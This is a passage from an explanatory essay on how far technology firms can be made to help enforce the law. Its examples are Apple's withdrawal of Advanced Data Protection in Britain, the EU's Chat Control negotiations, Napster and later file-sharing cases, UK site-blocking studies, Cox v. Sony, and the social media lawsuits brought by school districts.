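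They also asked which governments would get access. A company that unlocks messages for London will find it hard to refuse Beijing.

Two break-ins support the third reason. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's Greek network to listen to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, Chinese hackers got into American phone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. American cyber officials then advised people at risk to use end-to-end encrypted apps. Both cases involved telephone networks, and neither shows how well a carefully built store of keys would withstand attack.

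The GCHQ officials, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, proposed a design without such a store. The provider would add a police officer to a suspect's chat and suppress the notice that normally tells people someone has joined. The encryption would stay as it was, but users could no longer trust the app's list of who was in the conversation. A group of 47 companies, experts and campaign groups rejected the idea in a public letter in 2019, largely for that reason.

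Apple's practice also complicates the claim that any key held by a company is reckless. By default, Apple keeps the keys to most of what customers store in iCloud, its online storage service, and hands over data in response to warrants. This is riskier than letting only the customer hold the key, but many people accept the risk because they want to be able to recover their photographs if they lose their phone. Neither side has a good estimate of how much the risk grows when a government forbids the safer option.

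### Apple in the United Kingdom

At the end of 2022, Apple began offering Advanced Data Protection (ADP), a setting that moves the keys for iCloud backups, photos, notes and other files to the customer's devices. The news agency UNB noted that it was opt-in. Without ADP, an iCloud backup includes the key to the customer's stored iMessages, so Apple can decrypt those messages in response to a warrant, even though it encrypts them end to end in transit.

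The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a British minister give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to help investigators. The Home Office, the interior ministry, gave Apple one in January 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice covered the data of Apple customers worldwide and required Apple to remove protection where "reasonably practicable". The law forbids a company to disclose such a notice, but the *Washington Post* learned of this one in February. Apple then stopped offering Advanced Data Protection (ADP), its optional end-to-end encryption for more iCloud data, to new users in Britain and said that existing users would eventually have to turn it off. Apple told customers that it had never built a back door or master key "and we never will", and that 15 kinds of iCloud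 data that are end-to-end encrypted by default would stay that way.

American politicians objected to an order that covered Americans' data. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had dropped it. In October, the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September, limited to British users. A few days later, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, dismissed Apple's first case because of the "change in circumstances". Apple brought a second case in July 2026. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) give the official chronology in their judgment of 19 November 2026 and expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

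In that judgment the tribunal confirmed for the first time that Apple had received a notice. The judges were not persuaded by the government's argument that even admitting this would damage national security. They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. New British customers still could not switch ADP on as of 21 November, and Apple had set no deadline for existing users to switch it off, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

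After the order, a customer in Leeds can still encrypt a folder with VeraCrypt, one of TrueCrypt's free successors, before uploading it to iCloud. But Britain lost ADP, an option in the settings of a phone that millions of people already own, and with it strong protection for people who would turn it on but would never install a separate program. Apple has not published how many Britons used ADP. The government got most of what it wanted from British accounts. Martin observes that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing the feature.

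Apple withdrew ADP in one country and kept it unchanged in the others, much as Netscape had once shipped two browsers. EFF's argument that "breaking end-to-end encryption for one country breaks it for everyone" does not describe that outcome. It would be a strong objection to a back door in ADP, because customers everywhere use the same design.

The government argues that the notice restores an old position. A spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise a search of a suspect's house, parcel or car, that Apple had been helping the police under the law for years, and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Officers still need a separate warrant to read any particular account. The spokesperson added that elected governments and independent judges, not company boardrooms, should decide such matters. This last point has some force whatever one thinks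 of the notice, because Apple's choice of where to keep a key changed what British courts could obtain, and British voters had no say in it.

The privacy case starts from the same history. Apple offered ADP because thieves steal data from companies, and a thief who breaks into a data centre cannot read an account whose keys are only on its owner's devices. The people who most need that protection include journalists' sources and people hiding from violent partners, and they cannot know in advance whether they will be targets. Apple's lawyers also question whether the 2016 Act lets a minister regulate the security features a company sells, and whether the interference with everyone's privacy goes further than the purpose requires. Privacy International, a campaign group, has brought a parallel case with three other claimants. For nearly two years the public could not weigh the arguments on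 each side, because ministers would not confirm that there was a dispute.

### How the police adapted

Police forces have had to adapt to encryption on phones as well as in messages. After Apple began encrypting iPhones by default in 2014, the FBI said it was "going dark". In February 2016, the Justice Department obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help open the phone of a man who, with his wife, had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The department told the court that only Apple could do it. Six weeks later, it dropped the case because an outside contractor had opened the phone. The department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had not tried all of its own options before going to court.

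The FBI also overstated the size of the problem. Its director, Christopher Wray, said repeatedly that in the 2017 financial year agents had been unable to open 7,775 devices they had legal authority to search. In May 2018, the *Washington Post* reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The FBI admitted that programming errors had caused it to count devices more than once. Even if the true figure was 1,000, agents were unable to carry out a thousand authorised searches, and some of those devices presumably held evidence of serious crimes.

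Most of the adaptation since then has taken three forms. One is device forensics, in which officers connect a seized phone to a tool that exploits flaws in the phone's software to get past the lock and copy the contents. Upturn, a research group in Washington, found in *Mass Extraction* (2020) that at least 2,000 police agencies across all 50 American states had bought such tools, and had searched hundreds of thousands of phones since 2015, often without a warrant. Manhattan's district attorney spent about $10 million on a laboratory for this work. The public pays for the tools, and people also bear a burden when officers copy their entire phones to investigate shoplifting or a car crash.

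Police also use metadata, which end-to-end encryption mostly does not hide. An FBI guide from January 2021, obtained by a transparency group, shows how much the available data varies by app. WhatsApp could tell agents every 15 minutes whom a suspect was messaging. Signal could give only the date a person registered and the last date they connected. For iMessage, the guide pointed agents to iCloud backups, which Apple cannot read if the user has turned on ADP.

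The most productive method for police has been court-approved hacking. EncroChat sold modified phones for about €1,000 each, plus €1,500 for six months' service, and many of its customers were drug traffickers. In 2020, French and Dutch investigators put software on the phones that copied messages before they were encrypted. By June 2023, Europol, the EU's police agency, counted 6,558 arrests worldwide and close to €900 million in seized or frozen assets. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone company, ANOM, whose 12,000 devices led to more than 800 arrests in June 2021.

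These operations bear on the claim that smart criminals will always switch. Criminals did switch, but they crowded into a few specialist services, which gave police new points of control. Police could do more harm to organised crime by breaking into EncroChat than by reading the messages of everyone in Europe. But they can break into such services only a few times before criminals learn to avoid them, and hacking them does little against an offender who uses WhatsApp like everybody else.

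Government hacking also puts other people at risk. Investigators who rely on a software flaw have a reason not to tell the manufacturer, so everyone else's devices stay open to attack. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* recounts that the GCHQ officials made this point in their 2018 essay, saying that governments cannot both rely on hacking and disclose every weakness they find. In 2017, criminals spread a program called WannaCry using a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept for its own operations until somebody stole and published its tool. The attack led English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments.

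### Children's safety and the European Union

Child-protection bodies have the fewest other ways to detect crimes when messages are encrypted. Abused children often cannot call the police, and the people who trade pictures of the abuse have no reason to report each other. Investigators therefore depend on providers that scan messages and report what they find. In the United States, providers report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which received 36.2 million reports in 2023. It changed how it grouped duplicates in 2024 and counted 29.2 million incidents that year, a figure comparable with the 2023 total. Meta had started encrypting Messenger chats end to end by default in December 2023, which probably explains part of the drop, but nobody knows how many crimes went undetected as a result.

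A provider that cannot read messages on its servers can scan them only on the user's phone, before encryption. Apple announced such a system in 2021, to compare photos with a database of known abuse images, and shelved it in 2022 after criticism from security researchers and privacy groups. Matching known images produces few errors, but software that tries to recognise new abuse images, or an adult grooming a child, makes more. If a program wrongly flagged one innocent message in 10,000, scanning a billion a day would produce 100,000 false alarms, each about a private conversation. A phone that can search for abuse images can also search for other pictures, and the user cannot tell who chose the images in the database.

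The European Commission proposed in 2022 to let authorities order providers, including those of encrypted services, to scan messages. By late November 2026, negotiators for the Commission, the Parliament and the member governments had provisionally left out end-to-end encrypted messages and disagreed mainly about unencrypted ones, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). At least nine governments want to let providers search for known images, new images and grooming on their own initiative. The Parliament wants to limit searches to specific users and known material, with approval in advance.

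The exclusion of encrypted messages is now less certain. Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning should no longer explicitly protect them, according to a leaked document reported on 2 December in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). The German Bar Association warned that this could permit scanning on people's phones. Nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter against scanning without suspicion, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Patrick Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the proposal.

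Temporary rules apply until a permanent law is agreed. The previous ones lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228. Catherine De Bolle, the head of Europol, expressed grave concern about how the lapse would affect investigations, Agence Europe reported. In July the EU restored the legal basis for voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028, but the new rules exclude end-to-end encrypted messages because the Parliament insisted on it, CADE notes. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app for teenagers, scan under these rules. Negotiators aim to settle the permanent law on 8 December 2026.

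## File sharing: Napster, site blocking and the music industry

Napster brought free copies of songs to ordinary people by making copying easy, much as a few companies brought them strong encryption by making it the default. The program appeared in 1999, and by early 2001 tens of millions of people were using it to copy music from one another's computers. The record companies sued. Many people, not all of them Napster supporters, argued that copying would continue whoever won and that the industry should change how it sold music.

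Four Microsoft engineers made the best case for this view, at a time when their employer was selling software that locked music files against copying. In 2002, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways people share copied files, from discs that friends lend each other to peer-to-peer programs, which link users' computers directly. They started from three assumptions:

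1. Some of the people who buy any widely sold work will have it in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people to one another.

A lock on each disc therefore cannot keep a popular film from spreading, because once one buyer breaks the lock, everyone else can copy the unlocked version. This had already happened to DVDs. The code that broke their protection spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although American law made it a crime to produce such tools.

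"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" lists five things a sharing network needs: a way to put works in, connections to carry the copies, devices to play them, storage, and a search tool. It argues that ordinary technical progress was improving all five, and concludes that "the darknet-genie will not be put back into the bottle".

Biddle and colleagues' own history of file sharing shows that the law could hinder it. They reported that letters from copyright owners' lawyers had driven the early music websites out of the mainstream soon after they appeared, and that legal action had effectively closed Napster. Both depended on central servers, which made them easy to attack. Newer networks had no central server, but a tiny fraction of users supplied most of the files, and lawyers could trace those users' addresses. Biddle and colleagues thought the law could take away the searchable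 index of everything, but none of the other four things file sharing needed. People would then swap files among friends and classmates, where nobody could watch them. Popular songs would still travel quickly between overlapping groups, but if the groups stayed isolated, even weak copy protection would work well.

Of the four claims people make by saying "it cannot be stopped", the engineers therefore proved the one about determined users but did not settle the one about mass use. They recognized the difference. In 2002, when film files were large and connections slow, they wrote that people "must be very determined or price-sensitive" to download a film they could rent for a few dollars.

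### Napster in court

Napster's program sent a list of the music files on each user's computer to an index on the company's servers. Users searched the index and clicked on a title to download the song directly from another user's computer. Because every search went through Napster's servers, a court could limit the whole network by acting on one company.

In July 2000, Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered Napster to prevent all copying of the record companies' works. An appeal court suspended the order, and on 12 February 2001 it ruled in *A&M Records v. Napster* that Patel had gone too far by placing "the entire burden" on Napster. Under the ruling, the record companies had to tell Napster which songs they owned and which files contained them. Napster then had to block those files and monitor its index, but only within the limits of its system, because users typed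 the file names themselves and Napster could not open the files. Dividing the work this way made economic sense because the record companies knew best what they owned and only Napster could remove a name from the index.

Patel issued a new order on 5 March, and the two sides immediately disagreed about who had to do the searching. In its first report to the court, Napster (2001) complained that Sony had sent a catalogue of about 91,000 songs with file names for only about half of them. Napster had built two filters. One blocked any file whose name contained both the artist and the title of a listed song, using a list of about 26,000 artist-title pairs. The other blocked files whose names exactly matched any of about 6 million reported names, many of them duplicates.

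Users could easily get around filters that matched names. They misspelled titles, and a firm called Aimster offered a program that put them into pig Latin, a children's code that moves the first letters of a word to its end. The filters also blocked too much. When Metallica asked Napster to remove its recording of "Enter Sandman", the filters blocked Pat Boone's cover version too, and the band also claimed songs by the Rolling Stones in its notices. Napster said that its staff had spent more than 2,700 hours on the system and that a compliance team of 12 would cost nearly $1 million. That was a modest sum for a service with so many users, although Napster charged them nothing.

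At a hearing in April, Patel called the results "disgraceful". By then Napster had blocked more than 1.7 million files, but users were still getting round the filters by renaming songs. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, she told the company, "You created this monster, you figure it out." The appeal court had made the record companies responsible for songs they failed to identify, but Patel was now making Napster responsible for every identified song that got through, whatever the reason.

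Napster replaced its filters with audio fingerprinting, which compares the sound of a file with samples of copyrighted recordings, so a false file name no longer hides a song. It stopped file transfers at the start of July to install the new system. *Judge orders Napster offline* (Harris, 2001) reports that on 11 July Patel told Napster to block 100% of the unauthorised songs or stay offline indefinitely. Napster had reached 99.4%, which she judged insufficient. Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?* also gives a different measure from Napster's lawyer, Steven Cohen, who said the music industry's monitors had found only 174 copyrighted titles among 950,000 files. Cohen said that engineers would never reach zero, because "humans aren't perfect". Pinsent Masons reported that Hank Barry, Napster's chief executive, warned that the order threatened all file sharing between users over the internet.

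The record companies' lawyer replied that a single unauthorised song could reach millions of people. The engineers had also reasoned that one unlocked copy is enough to supply everyone, but the lawyer used the point to argue for shutting the service. A filter that misses six files in a thousand still lets through 6,000 in every million. But the lawyer's reasoning would rule out any filter, so demanding a perfect one meant, in practice, ordering the service to close.

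Writing for the appeal court in *A&M Records v. Napster*, Beezer (2002) upheld Patel's order. Napster argued that Patel had required a new kind of filter, although the appeal court had limited its duty to what its system could do. Beezer answered that Napster still only had to search its own index, and that the zero standard covered only songs the record companies had properly reported. For those songs, Napster had to do "everything feasible". A firm therefore could not reduce its duty by choosing to build a weak filter. Napster filed for bankruptcy that June and never reopened as a free service.

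### Grokster and the missing filters

Napster's closure led programmers to write file-sharing software without a central index. Grokster's software kept its index on users' computers, and a similar program, Morpheus, passed each search from one computer to the next. Once people had installed either program, its maker could not control what they did with it. A federal appeal court ruled that this made the software lawful. It relied on a 1984 Supreme Court decision that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders, because people could use them for substantial lawful purposes. A company could therefore avoid being shut down as Napster was by designing software whose use it could not control.

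The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2005, holding that a firm is liable if it distributes a product to promote copyright infringement. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, sets out the three kinds of evidence that persuaded the court: Grokster and the maker of Morpheus had tried to attract Napster's former users, their advertising income rose with use of the software, and neither had tried to develop filters or any other way to reduce infringement.

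The court warned in a footnote that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough alone, so the missing filters counted only together with the other evidence. American law never required every maker of copying software to build a filter, but a firm that went looking for infringers could not defend itself by saying it had no means of stopping them. Grokster closed that November and agreed to pay $50 million. A court closed LimeWire, a popular successor, in 2010.

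The record companies also sued or threatened to sue about 35,000 individual American users between 2003 and 2008, most of whom settled for a few thousand dollars. A Minnesota woman who fought her case ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in 2006 that the threats made people share fewer files, but that most of the music remained available. The lawsuits made the industry widely hated, and it largely abandoned them in late 2008.

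### Who has to search

Congress had already created four safe harbours in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. These free a company from liability for its users' acts if it meets set conditions, and they cover internet access, temporary copies, hosting and search tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes them as a compromise between copyright owners, who had feared mass copying, and internet firms, which had feared ruinous lawsuits over files they had never seen.

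For a site that hosts users' files, the main condition is notice-and-takedown, which works like this:

1. The owner of a song finds a copy on the site and sends a notice that identifies it.
2. The site removes the copy promptly and tells the user who posted it.
3. The user can object, and the site may restore the file unless the owner goes to court.

The site must also have a reasonable policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. But it doesn't have to look for infringement, and as Ochoa explains, courts have held that a site must know about a specific file, not just be generally aware of copying, before it has a duty to remove anything.

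Copyright owners therefore have to find the pirated copies. A singer who finds her song on a site can have it removed in a day, but may have to send another notice when a different user posts it the next morning. Large companies hire firms to search for copies and send notices. By late 2024, copyright owners had asked Google to remove more than 10 billion links from its search results. Imke Reimers (2016) found that sales of a publisher's books rose by 15% when a private company searched for pirated copies and had them removed. An author who cannot afford such a company has to do the searching herself or put up with the copies.

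In 2020, after a study of more than four years, the US Copyright Office concluded that the balance Congress had intended was "askew", to the disadvantage of copyright owners. It suggested that Congress clarify points such as when a site knows enough that it must act and what counts as a policy on repeat infringers, but it did not propose replacing the system.

The firms have a good case for the 1998 rule. A host cannot tell from a file alone whether the person who posted it has a licence, and some unlicensed uses are lawful, such as quotation in a review. Notices are often wrong, as Metallica's were, and a site that faced a lawsuit over every upload would remove anything doubtful. It is hard to see how anyone would have started YouTube in 2005 under a rule that made the site liable for each infringing video. These arguments support a limit on liability, but they do not establish that copyright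 owners can always search for infringing files at lower cost than sites can.

YouTube's own system suggests that copyright owners are often not the ones best placed to find unauthorised copies. In 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion, YouTube introduced Content ID. A copyright owner gives YouTube a reference copy of a song or film, and software compares every new upload with it. When they match, the owner can block the video, leave it up and track its audience, or take the advertising money. Owners choose the money for more than 90% of matches. Google said in 2018 that it had spent over $100 million on the system. Napster had used the same basic method in the summer of 2001, when a court ordered it to stay offline until its filter missed nothing. No court has required this of YouTube.

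YouTube offers Content ID mainly to companies that own large catalogues, so small artists still have to search for copies of their work and send notices, or pay a distributor for access. Uploaders also have to contest false matches. They dispute fewer than 1% of claims but win most of those disputes, so some of the undisputed claims are probably wrong too.

Congress moved part of the burden to universities as well. The Higher Education Opportunity Act of 2008 requires colleges that take part in federal student aid to warn students each year about illegal file sharing and to adopt plans to "effectively combat" it, including at least one technical measure. They must also offer legal alternatives as far as practicable. Film studios had lobbied for such a duty by claiming that college students caused 44% of their domestic losses from piracy. In January 2008, they admitted that an error had inflated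 the figure, which should have been about 15%, but Congress still passed the law that summer. The colleges had not written the software or sold the music, but they ran the networks that their students used and could lose federal money if they did nothing.

### Block one and another appears

The usual objection to closing a pirate site is displacement, meaning that its users move to another. The best test comes from Britain, where courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, to block pirate sites in three waves. The first, in 2012, covered the Pirate Bay, then the most popular pirate site. Another 19 sites followed in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied all three waves with records from a company that pays people to let it track their browsing. For the 2014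 wave, they had data on 24,620 people over seven months.

Danaher and colleagues compared people who had used the blocked sites a lot with people who had used them little. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because paid streaming was growing anyway. Even people who had rarely or never used the blocked sites increased their visits to paid services from 1.5 a month before the 2014 block to 2.2 after it. If blocking moves people to legal services, visits to those services should rise more among heavy users of the blocked sites, who lose more access, and the difference should appear when the block begins. General growth in streaming affects both groups, so the comparison removes its effect. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, so the researchers checked for similar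 trends in the months before each block.

| Block | Other pirate sites | Services that get round blocks | Paid streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site, May 2012 | Visits to other download sites rose | Rose | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, November 2013 | Visits to file-storage sites fell; other download sites did not lose visits | Rose | Up 8% |
| 53 sites, November 2014 | Visits fell | No clear change | Up 7–12% |

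The percentages are for people who had used the blocked sites. In 2014, visits to those sites fell by 88%, and some people who had not been visiting paid services began to do so. The researchers think the number of blocked sites made the difference because a user who loses one site usually knows another, while a user who loses 19 has to find an unfamiliar one, learn how it works and risk a virus, so a paid service looks like less trouble.

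The contrast may also be partly due to Netflix reaching Britain only in January 2012, which left Pirate Bay users with less to turn to when the site was blocked in May. The gains of 7 to 12% were small in absolute terms, at about one extra visit to a paid service every four to six months for each affected person. The results for 2012 and 2013 are less precise because the data cover ten groups of users instead of individuals. Each study period also ended three months after the block, before people had much time to find new sites.

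The film industry has an interest in these findings. The research came from a Carnegie Mellon University programme that receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, the Hollywood studios' trade body, and Danaher regularly consults for entertainment firms. The researchers state that nobody outside the team had oversight or editorial control. Their 2012 result offers some reassurance that the funding did not shape the findings, because it did not help studios that wanted courts to block one site at a time.

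The same programme produced the main study of Megaupload, a storage site from which people downloaded films. The US government seized its servers in January 2012. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) compared digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries where use of the site had varied widely. Almost 17% of Spanish internet users had visited Megaupload or its sister site in the month before the seizure, against less than 2% of Americans. After the closure, sales rose more in countries where more people had used the site. Danaher and Smith estimated that digital film revenue over the next 18 weeks was 6.5 to 8.5% higher than it would otherwise have been. They found no such pattern in the same season a year later. Three anonymous studios supplied the sales figures but had no control over the findings.

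Danaher and Smith point out that they counted none of the costs of the closure, and that the extra sales were a small fraction of the number of users who lost the site. Some of those users had stored lawful files there. Kyle Goodwin, who filmed school sports in Ohio, lost access to his business's videos and spent years asking a court to return them. Peukert and colleagues found in 2017 that cinema takings rose for big films after the closure but fell for small ones, possibly because people who watched pirated copies had been recommending the small films.

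Two studies found no lasting benefit. Poort and colleagues reported in 2014 that blocking the Pirate Bay in the Netherlands did not lastingly reduce piracy. Aguiar and colleagues (2018) studied the closure of Kino.to, a German site that listed links to pirated films. Legal viewing did not increase, and several new sites replaced the old one. An earlier version of their study was a working paper of the European Commission's research centre, where Aguiar was employed. These results do not contradict those of the other studies. Kino.to held only links, so closing it left the films online, while the seizure of Megaupload removed the files themselves. Few people could replace Megaupload's 25 million gigabytes of files, whereas a list of links could be replaced in days.

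### Enforcement and adaptation

An alternative to enforcement was to sell music in a better way. Biddle and colleagues had advised businesses to compete with the darknet on "convenience and low cost" and predicted that a seller would probably earn more from unlocked files than from locked ones. The record companies at first did the opposite. In late 2001, they opened two subscription services, MusicNet and pressplay, which limited how many songs customers could play and mostly kept them from moving songs to a portable player. Few people joined. In 2003, Apple opened its iTunes store, which sold single songs for 99 cents, and in 2009 it removed the copying locks. Spotify, a Swedish company that streams music with the record companies' permission, launched in 2008 with a free version funded by advertising.

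According to Danaher and Smith, recorded-music revenue fell by 50% in the ten years after Napster. Piracy did not cause all of the decline. Buyers could now pay for one song instead of a whole album, and the sale of CDs to people replacing old records was ending. A well-known study by Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007) found no evidence that file sharing reduced sales, but other economists have criticised its method, and most later research has found that file sharing harmed sales.

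Recorded-music revenue began to recover only when streaming grew. IFPI, the record companies' trade body, put worldwide revenue at $29.6 billion in 2024, the tenth year of growth in a row, with more than two-thirds of it from streaming. Revenue in 1999 was over $22 billion, or more than $40 billion in 2024 money, so the industry has recovered in cash terms but not after inflation. The losses in between fell partly on people who had no say in the dispute, such as record-shop staff and session musicians.

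Adaptation probably did more than enforcement, because revenue fell during years of lawsuits and closures and grew again with a service that most people found easier than piracy. But the two are hard to separate, because the record companies could demand payment from Apple and Spotify only after the courts had established that a service like Napster needed their permission. Enforcement also had measurable effects while it lasted. Adermon and Liang (2014) found that music sales in Sweden rose by 36% after a 2009 law made it easier to identify file sharers, then returned to normal after six months as enforcement slackened. In France, digital music sales rose by about 25% around the time of a law under which repeat offenders could lose their internet connection, according to a team that included Danaher and Smith.

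In a 2023 IFPI survey, 29% of people said they had used unlicensed means to listen to or obtain music. The engineers were right that copying would survive, but they did not predict that it would stop being the obvious way to hear a song. Their advice on convenience and price helps to explain that change.

### Cox v. Sony

The law has since moved part of the burden back to copyright owners. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record labels sent more than 163,000 notices to Cox Communications, an American internet provider, saying that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with warnings and ended with the loss of the account. In those two years, it cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A court ruled that this was not a reasonable policy, so Cox lost its safe harbour. In 2019, a jury awarded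 the labels $1 billion for infringement of 10,017 works.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict on 25 March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended that infringement. A copyright owner can show intent by proving that the provider encouraged people to infringe, as Grokster had, or that it offered a service tailored to infringement. Continuing to serve customers while knowing that some will infringe is not enough. Cox had discouraged infringement, and internet access has many lawful uses.

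Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the reasoning. She wrote that earlier decisions had left room for other kinds of liability, such as aiding and abetting, and that the majority had ruled these out without a meaningful explanation. She would have kept them available but rejected the labels' case because they had not shown that Cox meant to help anyone infringe. She also warned that the ruling "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". Providers had closed repeat infringers' accounts in return for protection from lawsuits, and they have little reason to continue if they face no realistic risk of losing one. Cox's own lawyer had agreed at the hearing that the safe harbour would not "do anything at all" after such a ruling, according to Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to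 the Dustbin*. Thomas replied that the 1998 law only gives providers extra defences and does not make them liable for anything.

A good practical argument supports the decision. A notice identifies an internet account, which may serve a family, a hotel or a student residence, and cutting it off punishes everyone who uses it. An access provider also has no file to take down, Ochoa notes, because the copying has already happened by the time the notice arrives. PBS's *Supreme Court sides with Cox in copyright battle with record labels* quotes Cox as saying the court had affirmed that internet providers "are not copyright police".

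Ochoa criticizes the majority for treating a service like a product. Sony sold a video recorder and never dealt with the buyer again, so it could not know which buyers would misuse it. Cox had a continuing relationship with each subscriber and received notices about particular accounts, so it could weigh each case. A rule requiring it to do so might have applied only after repeated notices and made the provider slow a connection before closing it, so it need not have meant disconnecting a hotel. The labels, however, had asked a jury to punish Cox with a sum that no estimate of their losses supported.

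The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could restore the old incentive by defining this kind of liability in the Copyright Act or by making some of the safe-harbour conditions compulsory. It adds that the ruling will also make it harder to sue online marketplaces, social media firms and makers of generative AI over what their users do. If Congress does not act, the labels can still sue services built for infringement or go back to suing subscribers.

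## Social media: children, schools and the companies' duties

Copyright is an exception to a broader American rule about online posts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of its users' posts, so a person defamed in a post can sue its writer but usually not the site. It also protects sites that remove posts in good faith, so companies can moderate as much or as little as they choose.

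Under that protection, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok grew to reach most American teenagers. When parents, teachers and legislators asked them to do more for children, the companies answered that nobody could review billions of posts without making many mistakes, that an app could not reliably determine a child's age on its own, and that a teenager shut out of one app would open another. Meanwhile, schools hired counsellors, confiscated phones and broke up fights that had started online.

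### What the companies said they could not do

In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, head of the company now called Meta, wrote that for some kinds of post, Facebook's reviewers made "the wrong call in more than 1 out of every 10 cases". In January 2025, he made the same point about scale to explain why Meta would take down fewer posts: "Even if they accidentally censor just 1% of posts, that's millions of people."

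The arithmetic is right, as it was for Napster's filter, but the number of mistakes also depends on how many reviewers a company hires and how long they have to look at each post. In August 2026, Meta agreed to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). A response within six hours may still be wrong, but Meta's size evidently did not stop it from committing to a standard.

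The companies have a stronger case on age checks. Most apps ask new users for a date of birth, and children lie about it. A stricter check needs an identity document, a face scan or a guess from the user's behaviour, and identity documents are a target for thieves. In October 2025, Discord, a chat service, said that a break-in at a contractor might have exposed photos of identity documents that about 70,000 users had sent in to settle disputes about their age.

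Meta wants Apple and Google to check users' ages. When it announced the August agreement, Meta (2026) argued that app stores "must provide developers with verified age information." One check when a parent sets up a phone could replace separate checks by dozens of apps, and fewer companies would hold the documents. Utah passed the first law of this kind in 2025. If Meta is right, the app stores are the cheapest cost avoider. But Meta would also save the expense of checking, and a check in the app store misses a child who uses a web browser or a parent's tablet.

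Meta can do more by itself than this argument implies. In the same announcement, it promised better software to identify teenagers "even if they give us an adult birthday". The states that sued Meta in 2023 alleged that it had received more than 1.1 million reports of under-13s on Instagram since 2019 and had closed only a fraction of the accounts. If so, the difficulty of guessing ages does not explain why the other accounts stayed open, because people had already reported them. Meta denied the allegations when it settled (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

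Meta wrote, about keeping teenagers off social media altogether, that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". A YouTube manager told Australian senators in October 2025 that their country's new age limit would be "extremely difficult to enforce", and TikTok warned them that it could push young people into "darker corners of the internet". Displacement is a reasonable worry, but its extent depends on how many services a rule covers, as it did when Britain blocked pirate sites. Meta also drew that conclusion and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, much as DuPont could safely give up CFCs only when its rivals had to as well.

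### Breathitt County

Breathitt County School District, in eastern Kentucky, has six schools and fewer than 2,000 pupils. Carolyn McDaniel, who ran its high school from 2016 to 2019, told Bloomberg that her two assistant principals spent at least half their time "on social media stuff". Pupils sneaked phones into class, filmed fights, vandalised property and bullied one another online. The superintendent, Phillip Watts, estimated in sworn testimony that these problems took up about a fifth of his working time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026).

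The district sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube for more than $60 million. The money would have paid for a 15-year programme to counteract the mental health and learning problems that the district blamed on social media (Ortutay 2026, *A school district's lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs*). That is $4 million a year, or over $2,000 a pupil, in a district with an annual budget of about $25 million. Plaintiffs have reason to ask for a lot, and no jury tested the figure. But the assistant principals' time was a real cost, and taxpayers had been paying it for years.

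In May 2026, weeks before the trial, the companies settled for about $27 million. Meta paid $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each, and YouTube just over $2 million. The total would fund the programme for less than seven years. The companies said they had resolved the case amicably, and a settlement is not an admission of liability. The companies had picked Breathitt to go first, as a typical small rural district.

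By December, more than 1,600 districts had filed similar complaints, according to *Taken for a Googley Ride* (Boninger, 2026). In November, YouTube agreed in principle to pay school districts around $3 billion and add safeguards for teenagers, Claims Journal reported in *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026). The deal will take effect only if a majority of the districts sign. Split equally among 1,600 districts, the money would come to about $1.9 million each, close to what YouTube paid Breathitt. Some districts are far larger than Breathitt, though, including Tucson, Arizona, which has about 40,000 pupils.

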